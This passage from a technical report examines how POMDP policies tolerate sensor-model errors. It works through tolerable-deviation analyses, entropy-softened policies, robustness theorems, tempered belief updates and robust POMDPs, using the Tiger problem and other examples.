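Percentage losses are also unreliable for comparing problems. If every reward in Tiger were one point higher, every policy would gain 20 points and the best policy would stay the same. But its value would then be 39.4, and a deviation of 0.0469 would reduce that by 42% instead of 85% (own calculation). A common minimum value is a fairer way to compare two policies in the same problem. If the value in Tiger must stay at or above 2.9, an agent that waits for a lead of three tolerates a deviation of 0.083, compared with 0.047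 for one that opens at a lead of two. The more cautious agent earns 3.1 points less when the sensor is as accurate as assumed (own calculation).

In the rock-sampling problem, no permitted deviation lowers the policy's value by more than about 35%, even when the sensor is as misleading as possible. This is probably because the policy makes little use of its sensor. When Kraske and colleagues analysed grids from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 for sticky errors, their software found between 192 and 43,008 adjustable probabilities, but only two mattered in each case.

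To check these results, Kraske and colleagues drew at least 100,000 random models at the edge of the permitted set for each problem. None lost more than the calculated worst case. They also drew models with sticky errors only, and the worst of these lost as much. Assuming that errors can change therefore did not make the answers more pessimistic in these three problems.

A separate analysis of sticky errors gave almost the same figures for Tiger. For the crying baby problem, it gave a smaller tolerable deviation, 0.4797 for an 85% drop, although in theory the sticky figure cannot be smaller. However, the two calculations used different versions of the problem. The sticky one covered 31 undiscounted steps and gave every possible observation a probability of at least 0.01.

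#### Computing time

The computing times clearly reflect the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of error. In these tests, the acceptable drop was 10%.

| Problem | States | Time for non-sticky errors | Time for sticky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 5 × 5 grid, 5 rocks | 801 | 1.7 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 grid, 6 rocks | 2,305 | 8.3 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Rocks, 7 × 7 grid, 7 rocks | 6,273 | 6 minutes | 3.5 hours |
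| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 0.006 seconds | 4.6 minutes |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 0.013 seconds | out of memory |

The times for sticky errors leave out some of the overhead, so the real difference is larger. The number of states does not reliably show how hard the sticky problem is. The method solved a rock-sampling problem with 6,273 states and two probabilities that mattered, but it ran out of memory on a version of Tiger with 14 states and ten probabilities that mattered.

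### Three case studies

#### A rover near sand

Kraske and colleagues also tested the rover on a small map, where it had to drive to a target. They accepted a 20% drop in value and found a tolerable deviation of 0.2, so the accuracy of the sand measurements could fall from 0.99 to 0.79. They then simulated 10,000 runs with the assumed sensor and with the worst permitted one. When the corridor was safe, the worse sensor made the rover take the long route more often, but it still reached the target. When the corridor was impassable, the rover entered it more often and got stuck. A single limit on the average drop in value combines delays and lost rovers, so its usefulness depends on how well the rewards weigh one against the other.

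In the simpler version of the problem, an acceptable drop of 10% is too generous. A rover that ignores its sensors and always takes the longer route earns 0.9. A rover that follows its measurements does worse than this once their accuracy falls below about 0.947, a deviation of 0.043 (own calculation), but a 10% drop allows a deviation more than twice as large. The designer should therefore also calculate the value of the best policy that needs no sensor, and treat it as the minimum acceptable value.

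#### A cancer test

In a simple model of cancer screening, a patient is healthy, has early or invasive cancer, or has died. The test misses early cancer 20% of the time and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. The policy waits at least four steps before testing and is worth 98.53 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the patient's health).

The tolerable deviation rises with the acceptable drop and reaches 1 at a drop of about 48 years, so even the most misleading permitted test cannot cause a larger drop. Kraske and colleagues attribute this limit partly to the time the policy spends waiting, which adds one year per step regardless of the test result. They also say that untreated cancer has only a 0.0012 probability of developing and leading to death.

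That second explanation is doubtful because the figure is the probability that a healthy patient dies after exactly three steps. It is the product of the probabilities of moving from healthy to early cancer (0.02), from early to invasive cancer (0.1) and from invasive cancer to death (0.6). Without treatment, every patient in this model eventually dies of cancer, after about 62 steps on average (own calculation). The disease usually takes a long time to develop, which limits the loss, but 48 years is still about half of the policy's value.

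#### Inspecting parts

In the third case, a machine inspects parts, half of which are faulty. One policy is designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for a machine that is 90.234% accurate. With the machine it was designed for, each policy accepts about one in 100 faulty parts. Kraske and colleagues then calculated how inaccurate the machine could become before each policy accepted more faulty parts than a set limit. The policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerated much more inaccuracy, except when the limit was too loose to restrict either policy.

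Simple rules show how this can happen. Suppose the policy for the better machine accepts a part after one passing result, while the policy for the worse machine requires two in a row and rejects the part after any failing result. The first would accept 1% of faulty parts and the second 0.95%, both close to the reported rate. If accepting up to 5% were tolerable, the machine would need to be at least 95% accurate under the one-result rule but only about 78% accurate under the two-result rule (own calculation), because a single wrong reading would no longer be enough to accept a faulty part.

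The reward in this case study penalizes only accepting faulty parts, not taking measurements or rejecting good parts. Under the two-result rule, a machine with 90.234% accuracy would reject 19% of good parts (own calculation), and the tolerable deviation would not reflect this. A policy that rejected every part would score perfectly with any sensor. A factory would need to include the cost of wasted parts before using such a comparison to choose a policy.

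### Limits of the guarantee

The method ignores observations to which the planning model gives zero probability. If the planning model assumes a perfect sensor, so that each state can produce only one observation, the set of permitted models contains only the planning model itself. The policy's performance then doesn't drop at any δ, and the algorithm returns a tolerable deviation of 1 (own calculation). Kraske and colleagues mention policies built on perfect observation as one reason for the analysis, but the result is informative for those policies only if the planning model gives the possible errors a small probability.

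A single δ also applies to every sensor and every state. An error of 0.05 raises Tiger's rate of false reports by a third, but multiplies the error rate of a 99% accurate sensor by six. If one reading is critical and the others hardly matter, the critical one determines the tolerated δ for all of them. Kraske and colleagues say their method does not identify which probabilities matter most, and they leave this for future work. For now, a designer could allow errors in one sensor at a time and keep the rest fixed.

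The calculation could overstate the tolerable deviation when a sensor has many possible readings. In Kraske and colleagues' model for non-sticky errors, δ limits the change in the total probability of all readings that lead to the same node. But if two of those readings may each become more likely by 0.05, their total can rise by 0.10. This does not affect Tiger, where the sensor has only two possible readings.

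In Tiger, an echo that repeats the first report does not change the accuracy of single reports, but it lowers the policy's value from 19.4 to −54.8 (own calculation). The echo belongs to the non-sticky set because each later report depends on the history, but only when δ is at least 0.85. A calibration test therefore has to check both how often reports are correct and whether successive reports are independent.

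When the reports are independent, the designer can compare the tolerable deviation with an estimate of the sensor's error. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, 2026) uses labelled data to obtain confidence intervals for perception errors. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 8,300 labelled reports to establish with 95% confidence that Tiger's accuracy is within 0.0149 of an observed 0.85. Staying within that margin limits the drop to 4.8 points. The general bound of Ross and colleagues needed about 4.3 million reports to limit the regret to 100 (own calculation). The tolerable deviation is much more useful here because it depends on the actual policy and its rewards.

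The worst case may still be unlikely. If Tiger's true accuracy is equally likely to be 0.0149 above or below the assumed value, the average drop is about 0.2 points, because the gain from a better sensor nearly offsets the loss from a worse one (own calculation). The 4.8-point limit matters more to a designer who will rely on one sensor for years, since its error will not average out.

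## Softened policies: when randomness helps and when it hurts

An ordinary policy takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the margin is small. If the sensor model is wrong, the agent may rank two actions with similar values in the wrong order and then make the same mistake every time it reaches that belief. A softened policy chooses at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimated values, so it sometimes takes the second-ranked action. Delecki and colleagues proposed a planner that produces such policies to protect against modelling errors. As before, Tiger figures without a named source are this report's own calculations.

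### The bonus for randomness

Entropy measures how random a choice is. If a policy takes action a with probability π(a), its entropy is

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a),

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action. With three actions, as in Tiger, it is at most log 3, or 1.10, when all three are equally likely. An entropy-regularised planner adds this entropy, multiplied by a temperature λ, to the reward at every step. The value of a belief b becomes

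U(b) = max over π of [Σₐ π(a) Q(b, a) + λH(π)],

where Q(b, a) is the expected reward for action a plus γ times the expected value of U at the next belief.

The maximum has a simple form. Let Z be the sum of exp(Q(b, a)/λ) over all actions, and let p(a) = exp(Q(b, a)/λ) / Z. Then Q(b, a) = λ log p(a) + λ log Z, and substituting this turns the bracket into

λ log Z − λ Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

The remaining sum is the relative entropy between π and p, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore p, known as the softmax distribution, and the value is

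U(b) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(b, a)/λ).

This function, called log-sum-exp, replaces the ordinary maximum and exceeds it by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions. As λ goes to zero, it approaches the maximum and the policy becomes the ordinary one.

Only differences between action values affect the probabilities. At temperature λ, an action whose value is d lower than another's is exp(−d/λ) times as likely to be chosen. The temperature is therefore in the same units as the reward, and a designer who doubles every reward must also double λ to keep the same policy.

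*Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) derives the softmax differently. Its agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random amount that only the agent knows. If these amounts follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices look to an outside observer like draws from a softmax.

### How the backup changes

Delecki and colleagues built their planner on point-based value iteration, which computes alpha vectors for a sample of beliefs. It alternates between adding beliefs to the sample and improving the vectors with a step called a backup. In the ordinary backup at a belief b, the planner goes through every action a and observation o, computes the next belief b′ and finds the vector with the highest value there. It calls this vector α_{a,o} and combines the results into one new vector per action:

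α_a(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) α_{a,o}(s′),

summing over next states and observations. It then keeps only the vector that is best at b.

The entropy-regularised version keeps a separate set of vectors for each action, because a softmax needs the values of all the actions. At b′, the planner takes the best vector from each set. It averages these vectors with softmax weights, rather than choosing the highest, and uses the average as α_{a,o}. The formula for α_a stays the same, but the planner adds every action's new vector to that action's set. It later removes vectors that are no longer useful. When the policy runs, the agent computes the value of each action at its current belief and samples an action from the softmax of those values.

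The averaging step that Delecki and colleagues print omits the bonus λH(p) from the objective. At b′ the averaged vector is therefore worth Σₐ p(a) Q(b′, a), which is lower than U(b′) by λH(p). Adding the bonus to every entry of the vector would correct this, since the probabilities in a belief sum to one. The omission hardly changes the policy in Tiger. At a temperature of 1 and a lead of two, the agent listens again with probability 0.33 under the full objective and 0.31 under the printed backup (own calculation).

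The bonus also makes U a poor forecast of reward. Under the full objective, U is 21.4 at the start of Tiger, but the policy's expected reward is only 18.0. To measure the drop, a designer has to evaluate the softened policy's reward in the planning model first. Otherwise the drop will include the bonus, which is not part of the reward the agent receives.

### The published tests

Delecki and colleagues tested softened policies on the Tiger problem, with an assumed accuracy of 0.85 and true accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. They computed policies for 30 temperatures, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100, and estimated each policy's value from 100 rollouts of 100 steps.

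| True accuracy | Largest gain over the ordinary planner |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 11.81 |
| 0.6 | 22.62 |

The gains at 0.6 and 0.7 occurred at temperatures near 1. When the sensor was as accurate as assumed, no softened policy beat the ordinary one, and at high temperatures the policies did much worse because their choices were nearly uniformly random. According to Delecki and colleagues, the gains occur because entropy regularisation makes a policy rely less on the observation model.

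Each figure is the gain at the best of 30 temperatures, chosen separately for each true accuracy. The lowest temperatures give almost the ordinary policy, so the largest gain could hardly be below zero, and the 0.0 at an accuracy of 0.9 does not mean that softening is harmless with a good sensor. A designer has to choose one temperature without knowing the true accuracy.

The estimates are also noisy, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. With 100 rollouts per policy, the standard error of a difference is about 8 points at an accuracy of 0.7, and choosing the best of 30 results exaggerates the gain, so the measured 11.81 is weak evidence on its own.

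Delecki and colleagues do not state Tiger's discount factor or which accuracy the agent used to update its belief at test time. The results suggest it used the assumed accuracy. If it had used the true one, the ordinary policy would have had no regret at these accuracies, so softening could not have improved it.

Their second test, GridWorld, concerns errors in the transition model. An agent can reach a goal through a narrow passage between failure cells or by a longer, safer route. The goal is worth 1 and a failure −1. The planner assumed that every move succeeds, but in the tests the agent stayed where it was with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The largest gains from softening were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.06 respectively, at a temperature of about 0.02. The ordinary policy always took the passage, while the softened one sometimes took the safer route. The sensor model was correct, so this test doesn't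 measure how softening performs under sensor errors.

These results date from 2024, and no later published work seems to test the planner with a wrong sensor model. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) cites the method but studies whether a learning algorithm settles on a solution.

### Where the gain in Tiger comes from

An exact calculation can replace the noisy estimates by applying a softmax with a temperature of 1 to the optimal action values for an accuracy of 0.85. At a lead of two, opening the door is worth 25.1 and listening is worth 24.4. The difference is only 0.70, so the agent listens again with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.70), or about a third of the time. At a lead of one, opening is worth 9.5 less than listening, so the agent opens only about once in 14,000 visits. At a lead of three, it listens again 8% of the time. Softening therefore has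 a large effect only at a lead of two, where it makes the agent more likely to wait for a lead of three.

| True accuracy | Value of the softened policy | Gain over the ordinary policy | Share of the regret recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −88.0 | 20.6 | 23% |
| 0.70 | −34.3 | 11.4 | 30% |
| 0.75 | −13.2 | 6.8 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 34% |
| 0.85 | 18.0 | −1.4 | – |
| 0.90 | 28.6 | −4.5 | – |

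The gains at accuracies of 0.60 and 0.70 are close to the published 22.62 and 11.81, so the effect is real despite the small samples. But at both accuracies the softened agent recovers less than a third of the regret and still does worse than an agent that never opens a door, which scores −20. At 0.90, the softened agent loses 4.5 points because it keeps listening after it has enough evidence.

At a true accuracy of 0.70, nearly all of the 11.4-point gain comes from the decision at a lead of two. In the planning model, listening there is worth 0.70 less than opening, but in the true model it is worth 8.2 more, because the correct belief is 0.845 rather than 0.970. With each visit weighted by its discount, the agent reaches this decision a little over four times per run. It listens in a third of these cases and gains 8.2 each time.

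The softened policy beats the ordinary one only when the true accuracy is below about 0.83. Below roughly the same accuracy, waiting for a lead of three also becomes better than opening at a lead of two. Above it, the agent's extra listening is wasted.

#### The choice of temperature

The same calculation at other temperatures shows how quickly the benefit disappears.

| Temperature | True accuracy 0.60 | True accuracy 0.70 | True accuracy 0.85 |
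|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary policy) | −109 | −46 | 19 |
| 1 | −88 | −34 | 18 |
| 2 | −84 | −33 | 16 |
| 5 | −105 | −50 | 8 |
| All actions equally likely | −607 | −607 | −607 |

At a temperature of 2, the agent does slightly better with the poor sensors and slightly worse with the assumed sensor. At a temperature of 5, it opens a door after a single report 13% of the time, which cancels the benefit of listening longer at a lead of two. No temperature in the table gets close to the best possible values for the poor sensors, −17.8 and −7.7.

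The temperature has to be high enough to make listening likely at a lead of two, where the action values differ by 0.70, but low enough to keep opening unlikely at a lead of one, where they differ by 9.5. In a problem where these gaps are closer in size, a temperature that corrects one decision may spoil others.

In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) chose the strongest bonus that reduced performance in the training environment by less than 5%. This rule can be applied without knowing the error. In Tiger, a temperature of 1 reduces the value at the assumed accuracy by 7%, so the rule would require a slightly lower temperature and give a smaller gain.

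### When softening does harm

If the planner assumes an accuracy of 0.80 instead of 0.85, softening hurts. The best policy for 0.80 waits for a lead of three. At a lead of two, listening is now worth 1.5 more than opening, so at a temperature of 1 the softened agent opens early on 18% of its visits to that lead. If the true accuracy is 0.70, the softened agent gets −17.8, while the ordinary policy for 0.80 gets −12.7.

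Each early opening loses 7.8 points in the true model, five times the loss the planner's model predicts. The softened agent also listens again 18% of the time when it has a lead of three. This helps a little because the sensor is so poor, but not enough to make up for the early openings.

In both cases the sensor was worse than assumed and the temperature was 1. The results differ because of a general identity, in which the gain from softening is a sum over the beliefs the agent reaches and the actions it might take there instead of the ordinary policy's choice. Each term is the product of the discounted number of visits to the belief, the probability that the agent takes the other action, and the amount by which that action is better in the true model. Softening can therefore help or hurt, because the planning model determines how often the agent takes the runner-up, whether or not that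 action is better in the true model.

Softening therefore protects against an overrated sensor if the close second choice is the cautious one. At the critical lead, the second choice is to listen again when the planner assumes 0.85, but to open a door when it assumes 0.80. Delecki and colleagues' explanation, that a softened policy relies less on the observation model, fits only the first case. In the second, the softened policy sometimes acts on less evidence than the ordinary one, which amounts to relying more on the sensor.

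The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument for robustness, which is that when several actions have similar expected returns, the policy can keep some probability on all of them instead of committing too early. But those returns are estimated with the planning model, so a wrong choice can lose much more than the estimates suggest. In Tiger, opening is better by 0.70 in the planning model in one case, when listening is actually better by 8.2. In another, listening is better by 1.5 in the planning model, but the actual gap is 7.8.

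The action the plan ranks second can also provide better evidence than the one it ranks first. In the version of Tiger where the agent can also look behind the doors, the ordinary plan never looks. But when the lead is zero, looking is worth only 1.4 less than listening, so a softened agent with a temperature of 1 looks 20% of the time at that lead. With a true accuracy of 0.60, softening raises the value from −108.6 to about −71. This gain of about 38 compares with 20.6 when the agent can't look, though the best policy, which always looks, gets 5.1.

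A designer can estimate whether softening will help before running any tests. The planner has already computed the action values, so the designer only needs to list the beliefs at which the best two actions differ in value by no more than a few times the temperature, and see which action ranks second. When the sensor is worse than assumed, softening will probably help if the second-best action gathers more evidence or is easy to undo, and will probably hurt if that action commits the agent early.

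### What the robustness theorems cover

Several papers prove that adding an entropy bonus is equivalent to planning against an opponent who can change the problem. These results are a common reason to expect softened policies to be robust, but most concern reward errors in problems where the agent sees the state.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience with an entropy bonus added to its reward. It shows that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, the reward plus the bonus equals the policy's reward under the worst reward function in a certain set. An opponent choosing from this set can lower the rewards only by a limited amount, but it can look at the policy first and concentrate its changes on the actions the agent takes most often.

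They illustrate the result with a choice between two actions worth 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the softmax takes the better action with probability 0.73. Up to a constant, the worst reward the opponent can choose for an action is its original reward minus log π(a). This gives 2 + 0.31 for the first action and 1 + 1.31 for the second (own calculation). Both equal 2.31, so the agent could not do better by changing its probabilities.

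In Tiger at a lead of two, opening is better than listening by 0.70, so a shift of 0.70 in their relative value would make them equally good. If the sensor's true accuracy is 0.70, the relative value shifts by 8.9, which makes listening better by 8.2. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about a sensor error of this size, even though the softened policy happens to respond in the right direction.

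#### Errors in the transitions

For errors in the transition probabilities, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on the worst-case reward, and it requires training on a different reward function. Over T steps, this function is 1/T times the logarithm of the original reward, plus the entropy of the next state. They state that the learner is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. The set of permitted errors grows with the policy's entropy, and in their experiments only a relatively large entropy bonus gave robustness. The bound does not apply to the test above, because Delecki and colleagues' planner uses the ordinary reward, and the bound requires positive rewards while most of Tiger's are negative.

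Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show that planning with a policy regulariser such as entropy is a special case of planning with uncertain rewards. Covering uncertain transitions requires an additional term that depends on the value function. In an extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) add learning algorithms that include this term and state explicitly that policy regularisation alone does not cover errors in the dynamics.

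The dependence on values makes sense because a wrong transition matters only to the extent that the possible next states differ in value. The same is true of a false report, which does much more harm at some leads in Tiger than at others. An entropy bonus depends only on the action probabilities, so it does not account for these differences.

Ashlag and colleagues prove that no regulariser of this kind can match planning against uncertain transitions. Suppose every action in every state gives the same reward. Changing the transitions cannot change the total reward, so a term that accounted exactly for transition errors would have to be zero for every policy. A regulariser that ignores the rewards would therefore have to be zero in every other problem too. The same argument works for observations (our extension). With constant rewards, a wrong sensor cannot reduce the total reward, but a random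 policy still gets a positive entropy bonus.

They also prove that entropy regularisation can worsen the average of an agent's worst outcomes by any amount, because it does not favour policies with consistent results. This matters for problems like Tiger, where much of the loss comes from the rare times the agent opens the wrong door.

#### Errors in the observations

| Work | Rewards | Transitions | Observations |
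|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine | Exact equivalence | Lower bound, with a different reward | Not covered |
| Derman and colleagues | Exact equivalence | Equivalence with an added value-dependent term | Not covered |
| *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) | Equivalence for a family of regularisers | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ashlag and colleagues | Exact equivalence | No exact equivalence; a lower bound for another kind of entropy | Not covered |

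None of these works covers observation errors directly. Their results might extend to such errors because a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs. Demirci and colleagues use this equivalence to reduce robustness in a POMDP to robustness in the belief problem. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) suggest but do not prove that Eysenbach and Levine's result might carry over too, if the set of permitted errors is adapted to the more complicated belief space.

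In Tiger, such a proof would have to handle errors in both rewards and transitions. With the lead as the state, the planner's model gives opening at a lead of two an expected reward of 6.7, and the next report a 0.83 probability of agreeing with the lead. If the sensor's true accuracy is 0.70, the expected reward is −7.1 and the probability of agreement is 0.64. A wrong sensor model causes both kinds of error at every lead, so a theorem about reward errors alone would not be enough.

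*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) shows that for any set of reward functions, there is some reward for which maximum-entropy learning gives the robust policy. But that reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so the designer has to solve the robust problem before writing down the reward.

### Experiments with learned policies

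Most experiments on the robustness of entropy-regularised learners change the environment but not the sensor. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to insert a peg, with and without an entropy bonus, and then searched for the hole displacement that harmed each policy most. Both policies succeeded when the displacement was small, but only the one trained with the bonus still succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimetres. It had learned many routes to the hole, whereas the ordinary policy always used the same one. This fits the condition for softening to help, because other routes still worked when the preferred one failed.

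Ashlag and colleagues found a limit to this advantage. They trained agents to cross an empty grid and then added obstacles, running 200 episodes for each of 25 random seeds. An entropy bonus on actions helped when small obstacles were scattered over the grid. It helped less when one large wall blocked the way, because randomness in single actions moves the agent around near its usual path without sending it along a different one. A bonus for visiting a wide range of states worked better against the wall.

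Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues ran the most direct test with noisy observations. They trained controllers without sensor noise for two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, using five strengths of entropy bonus and ten independent runs for each. They then added normally distributed noise to the readings at three levels and measured the relative increase in the cost function.

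On the Lorenz system, a stronger entropy bonus made the controllers less sensitive to noise throughout the range. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, the bonus also helped overall, but increasing it beyond a certain point made the controllers more sensitive.

These controllers were softened differently from the Tiger policy. The bonus fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so every agent trained on the same objective for the rest. The bonus must have worked by steering the learner towards a different solution. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the more robust neural networks tended to have smaller weights, which usually means that the output changes less when the input changes slightly. In Tiger, the gain comes entirely from random choices at run time. At a temperature of 1, an agent that always took the softened policy's most likely action would behave exactly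 like the ordinary agent.

The controllers also reacted only to the latest reading and kept no belief, so the experiment tests whether a small disturbance in a reading causes a large change in the action. It does not test how assuming the wrong sensor accuracy affects the weighing of accumulated evidence, which is the cause of the loss in Tiger.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) examines the most likely action of entropy-regularised policies. In problems with constraints, such as cells the agent must avoid, that action keeps the agent further from the constraints as the training temperature rises, which protects it against noise in its actions. This is probably because a position with more safe options allows more entropy later. An agent with a noisy position sensor might benefit from the same margin, but the experiments disturb the actions, not the sensor.

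Adding an entropy bonus can also hurt performance. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes control tasks in which maximum-entropy learners fail although ordinary ones succeed. These tasks require precise actions, but the bonus draws the learner towards states that leave more room for randomness. A designer who adds entropy to guard against a sensor error could therefore get a policy that fails even with a perfect sensor.

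Two studies from 2026 show that an entropy bonus does not fully protect a learner from sensor noise. Both use soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, mild observation noise during training greatly reduced the algorithm's final performance on two difficult tasks, making a simulated four-legged robot run and a humanoid walk. Action noise noticeably reduced performance only at higher levels, though the two noise scales are not directly comparable.

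*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) tested trained agents with increasing sensor noise and measured how far their velocity distribution moved from the noise-free one. For soft actor-critic, the distance grew from 0.04 at the lowest noise level to 0.80 at the highest. These results don't isolate the effect of entropy, because that would require training the same algorithm with entropy bonuses of several strengths, as Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues did.

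## Planning for a worse sensor or for a set of sensors

A softened policy still uses the assumed accuracy to interpret sensor reports, and in Tiger it removes only about a third of the regret. A designer who suspects that the sensor is worse than estimated can instead plan with a lower accuracy. Robust planners extend this idea to a set of models and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. Tiger figures without a named source were again calculated for this report.

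### Planning with a lower accuracy

Suppose the designer's best estimate of the sensor accuracy in Tiger is 0.85. Planning with 0.80 instead gives a policy that waits for a lead of three before opening a door. The table compares this policy with the ordinary policy for 0.85 and with the softened version of the ordinary policy at a temperature of 1.

| True accuracy | Ordinary policy for 0.85 | Softened policy for 0.85 | Ordinary policy for 0.80 |
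|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −108.6 | −88.0 | −47.8 |
| 0.70 | −45.7 | −34.3 | −12.7 |
| 0.75 | −20.0 | −13.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.85 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 0.90 | 33.1 | 28.6 | 22.0 |

The policy planned for an accuracy of 0.80 does best at every true accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80. At 0.70, it recovers 87% of the regret, compared with 30% for the softened policy. If the estimate of 0.85 was right, it loses 3.1 points. This loss is small enough that, if the true accuracy is either 0.85 or 0.75, planning for 0.80 has the higher expected value once the probability of 0.75 exceeds 14%.

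The designer does not have to choose the lower accuracy precisely, because every assumed value between about 0.75 and 0.83 gives the same policy. But assuming a lower accuracy helps only where acting too early is the worse mistake, and in Tiger this stops being true if the penalty for meeting the tiger falls from 100 to 20. Too much pessimism also did harm in Cooper and Velasquez's diagnosis task.

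### Tempering the belief update

A designer can also keep the plan and make the agent give less weight to each observation. Tempering does this by raising the observation probability in Bayes' rule to a power c between 0 and 1:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o)ᶜ × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

The agent then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A power of 1 gives the ordinary update, and a power of 0 ignores the observation. Tempering changes the belief, and the agent still takes the best action for that belief, so tempering is unrelated to the temperature of a softened policy.

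In Tiger, a report tempered with power c multiplies the odds by (p/q)ᶜ, where p is the assumed accuracy and q is 1 − p. With a power of 0.7, the factor for an accuracy of 0.85 falls from 5.67 to 3.37, which is the ordinary factor for an accuracy of 0.77. For any sensor with two symmetrical reports, tempering is the same as updating with a lower accuracy, pᶜ / (pᶜ + qᶜ). At a lead of two, the tempered belief is 0.919, below the commitment point of 0.960, so the agent listens again. At a lead of three, the belief is 0.974 and the agent opens a door. Any power between about 0.61 and 0.92 makes the agent wait for a lead of three.

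A designer cannot simply carry over a power that worked for one sensor to another, because the same power can have a different effect. With normally distributed noise, tempering is equivalent to dividing the assumed variance by the power c. In Hoey and Poupart's version of Tiger, a power of 0.7 raises the assumed standard deviation from 0.965 to 1.15. That corresponds to an accuracy of 0.81 in the two-report version, whereas applying the same power directly to the two-report version gives 0.77.

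Tempering is well suited to a sensor that repeats itself. If a fault makes every report arrive twice, an ordinary agent counts each piece of evidence twice, and tempering with a power of 0.5 corrects this exactly. But no fixed power can correct an echo that repeats the first report until a door opens. During the echo, the correct belief stays at 0.85, while the tempered belief keeps rising.

Tempering cannot make the agent seek better evidence, because the plan stays the same. In the version of Tiger where the agent can also look behind the doors, a tempered agent whose plan assumes an accuracy of 0.85 never looks, while an agent that plans for 0.60 looks every time. Tempering also cannot be applied to a finite-state controller, which has no belief to update.

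### Planning against a set of models

A robust POMDP replaces the single numbers in the model with an uncertainty set, usually an interval for each probability. Planning becomes a game against an imagined opponent, called nature, that picks the probabilities from this set. If V(π, M) is the value of policy π in model M, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over M in the set of V(π, M)].

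Suppose the sensor's accuracy in Tiger could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. Any policy that waits for a fixed lead has a lower value when the sensor is less accurate, so its worst case is 0.70. The best policy at 0.70 waits for a lead of four, and its value is −7.7 there and higher at higher accuracies. No policy can guarantee more than −7.7, because that is the best possible value at 0.70.

In this case, robust planning gives the same policy as assuming the lowest accuracy in the set, because the sensors can all be ranked by a single number. If the set contained one microphone that is poor on the left and another that is poor on the right, the worst model could depend on the policy, and the planner would have to search for it.

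#### Why the belief is no longer enough

An agent needs the observation model to update its belief, but in a robust POMDP it does not know which of the possible models applies. After two matching reports in Tiger, the correct belief that the tiger is behind the reported door could be anywhere from 0.845, if the sensor's accuracy is 0.70, to 0.988, if it is 0.90.

The history also contains information about the sensor's accuracy that is lost if the agent keeps only a single belief or the lead. Ten reports of "left" and eight of "right" give the same lead as two of "left" and none of "right", but if the accuracy is fixed and unknown, the contradictions in the longer history suggest a poor sensor. The eight extra reports on each side multiply the odds that the accuracy is 0.70 rather than 0.90 by about 880, so the agent should be less confident about the tiger's position than after the shorter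 history.

Rasouli and Saghafian (2018), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give a different sufficient statistic for problems with ambiguous transition probabilities. Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, keeps a belief but updates it with the probabilities that are worst for the agent. The robust value of a belief b is

V(b) = max over a of min over P of Σₛ b(s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′, o | s) V(b′)],

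where the inner sum runs over next states and observations. P is any permitted set of probabilities for them, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives with P.

Osogami proves that this function is convex if the uncertainty set is convex, so a planner can approximate it from below with alpha vectors, although an exact description may need infinitely many. His algorithm computes vectors for a finite sample of beliefs. For each belief and action, it finds the worst-case probabilities in the set by solving an optimisation problem, which is a linear program if linear inequalities define the set. At run time, the agent solves the same problem for its current belief and uses the resulting probabilities in Bayes' rule. In Tiger, if the sensor's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, the agent would treat every report as 70% accurate.

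The resulting belief is correct only if the worst-case model actually holds, so a designer should not treat it as the agent's best estimate of the state. Osogami tested the method on Heaven and Hell, a navigation problem in which one of two destinations brings a reward and the other a penalty. The sensor's rate of false observations could differ from the assumed rate by up to a constant factor. The planner took 24 seconds to find a policy that Osogami reports is robust to this error.

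#### The order of moves

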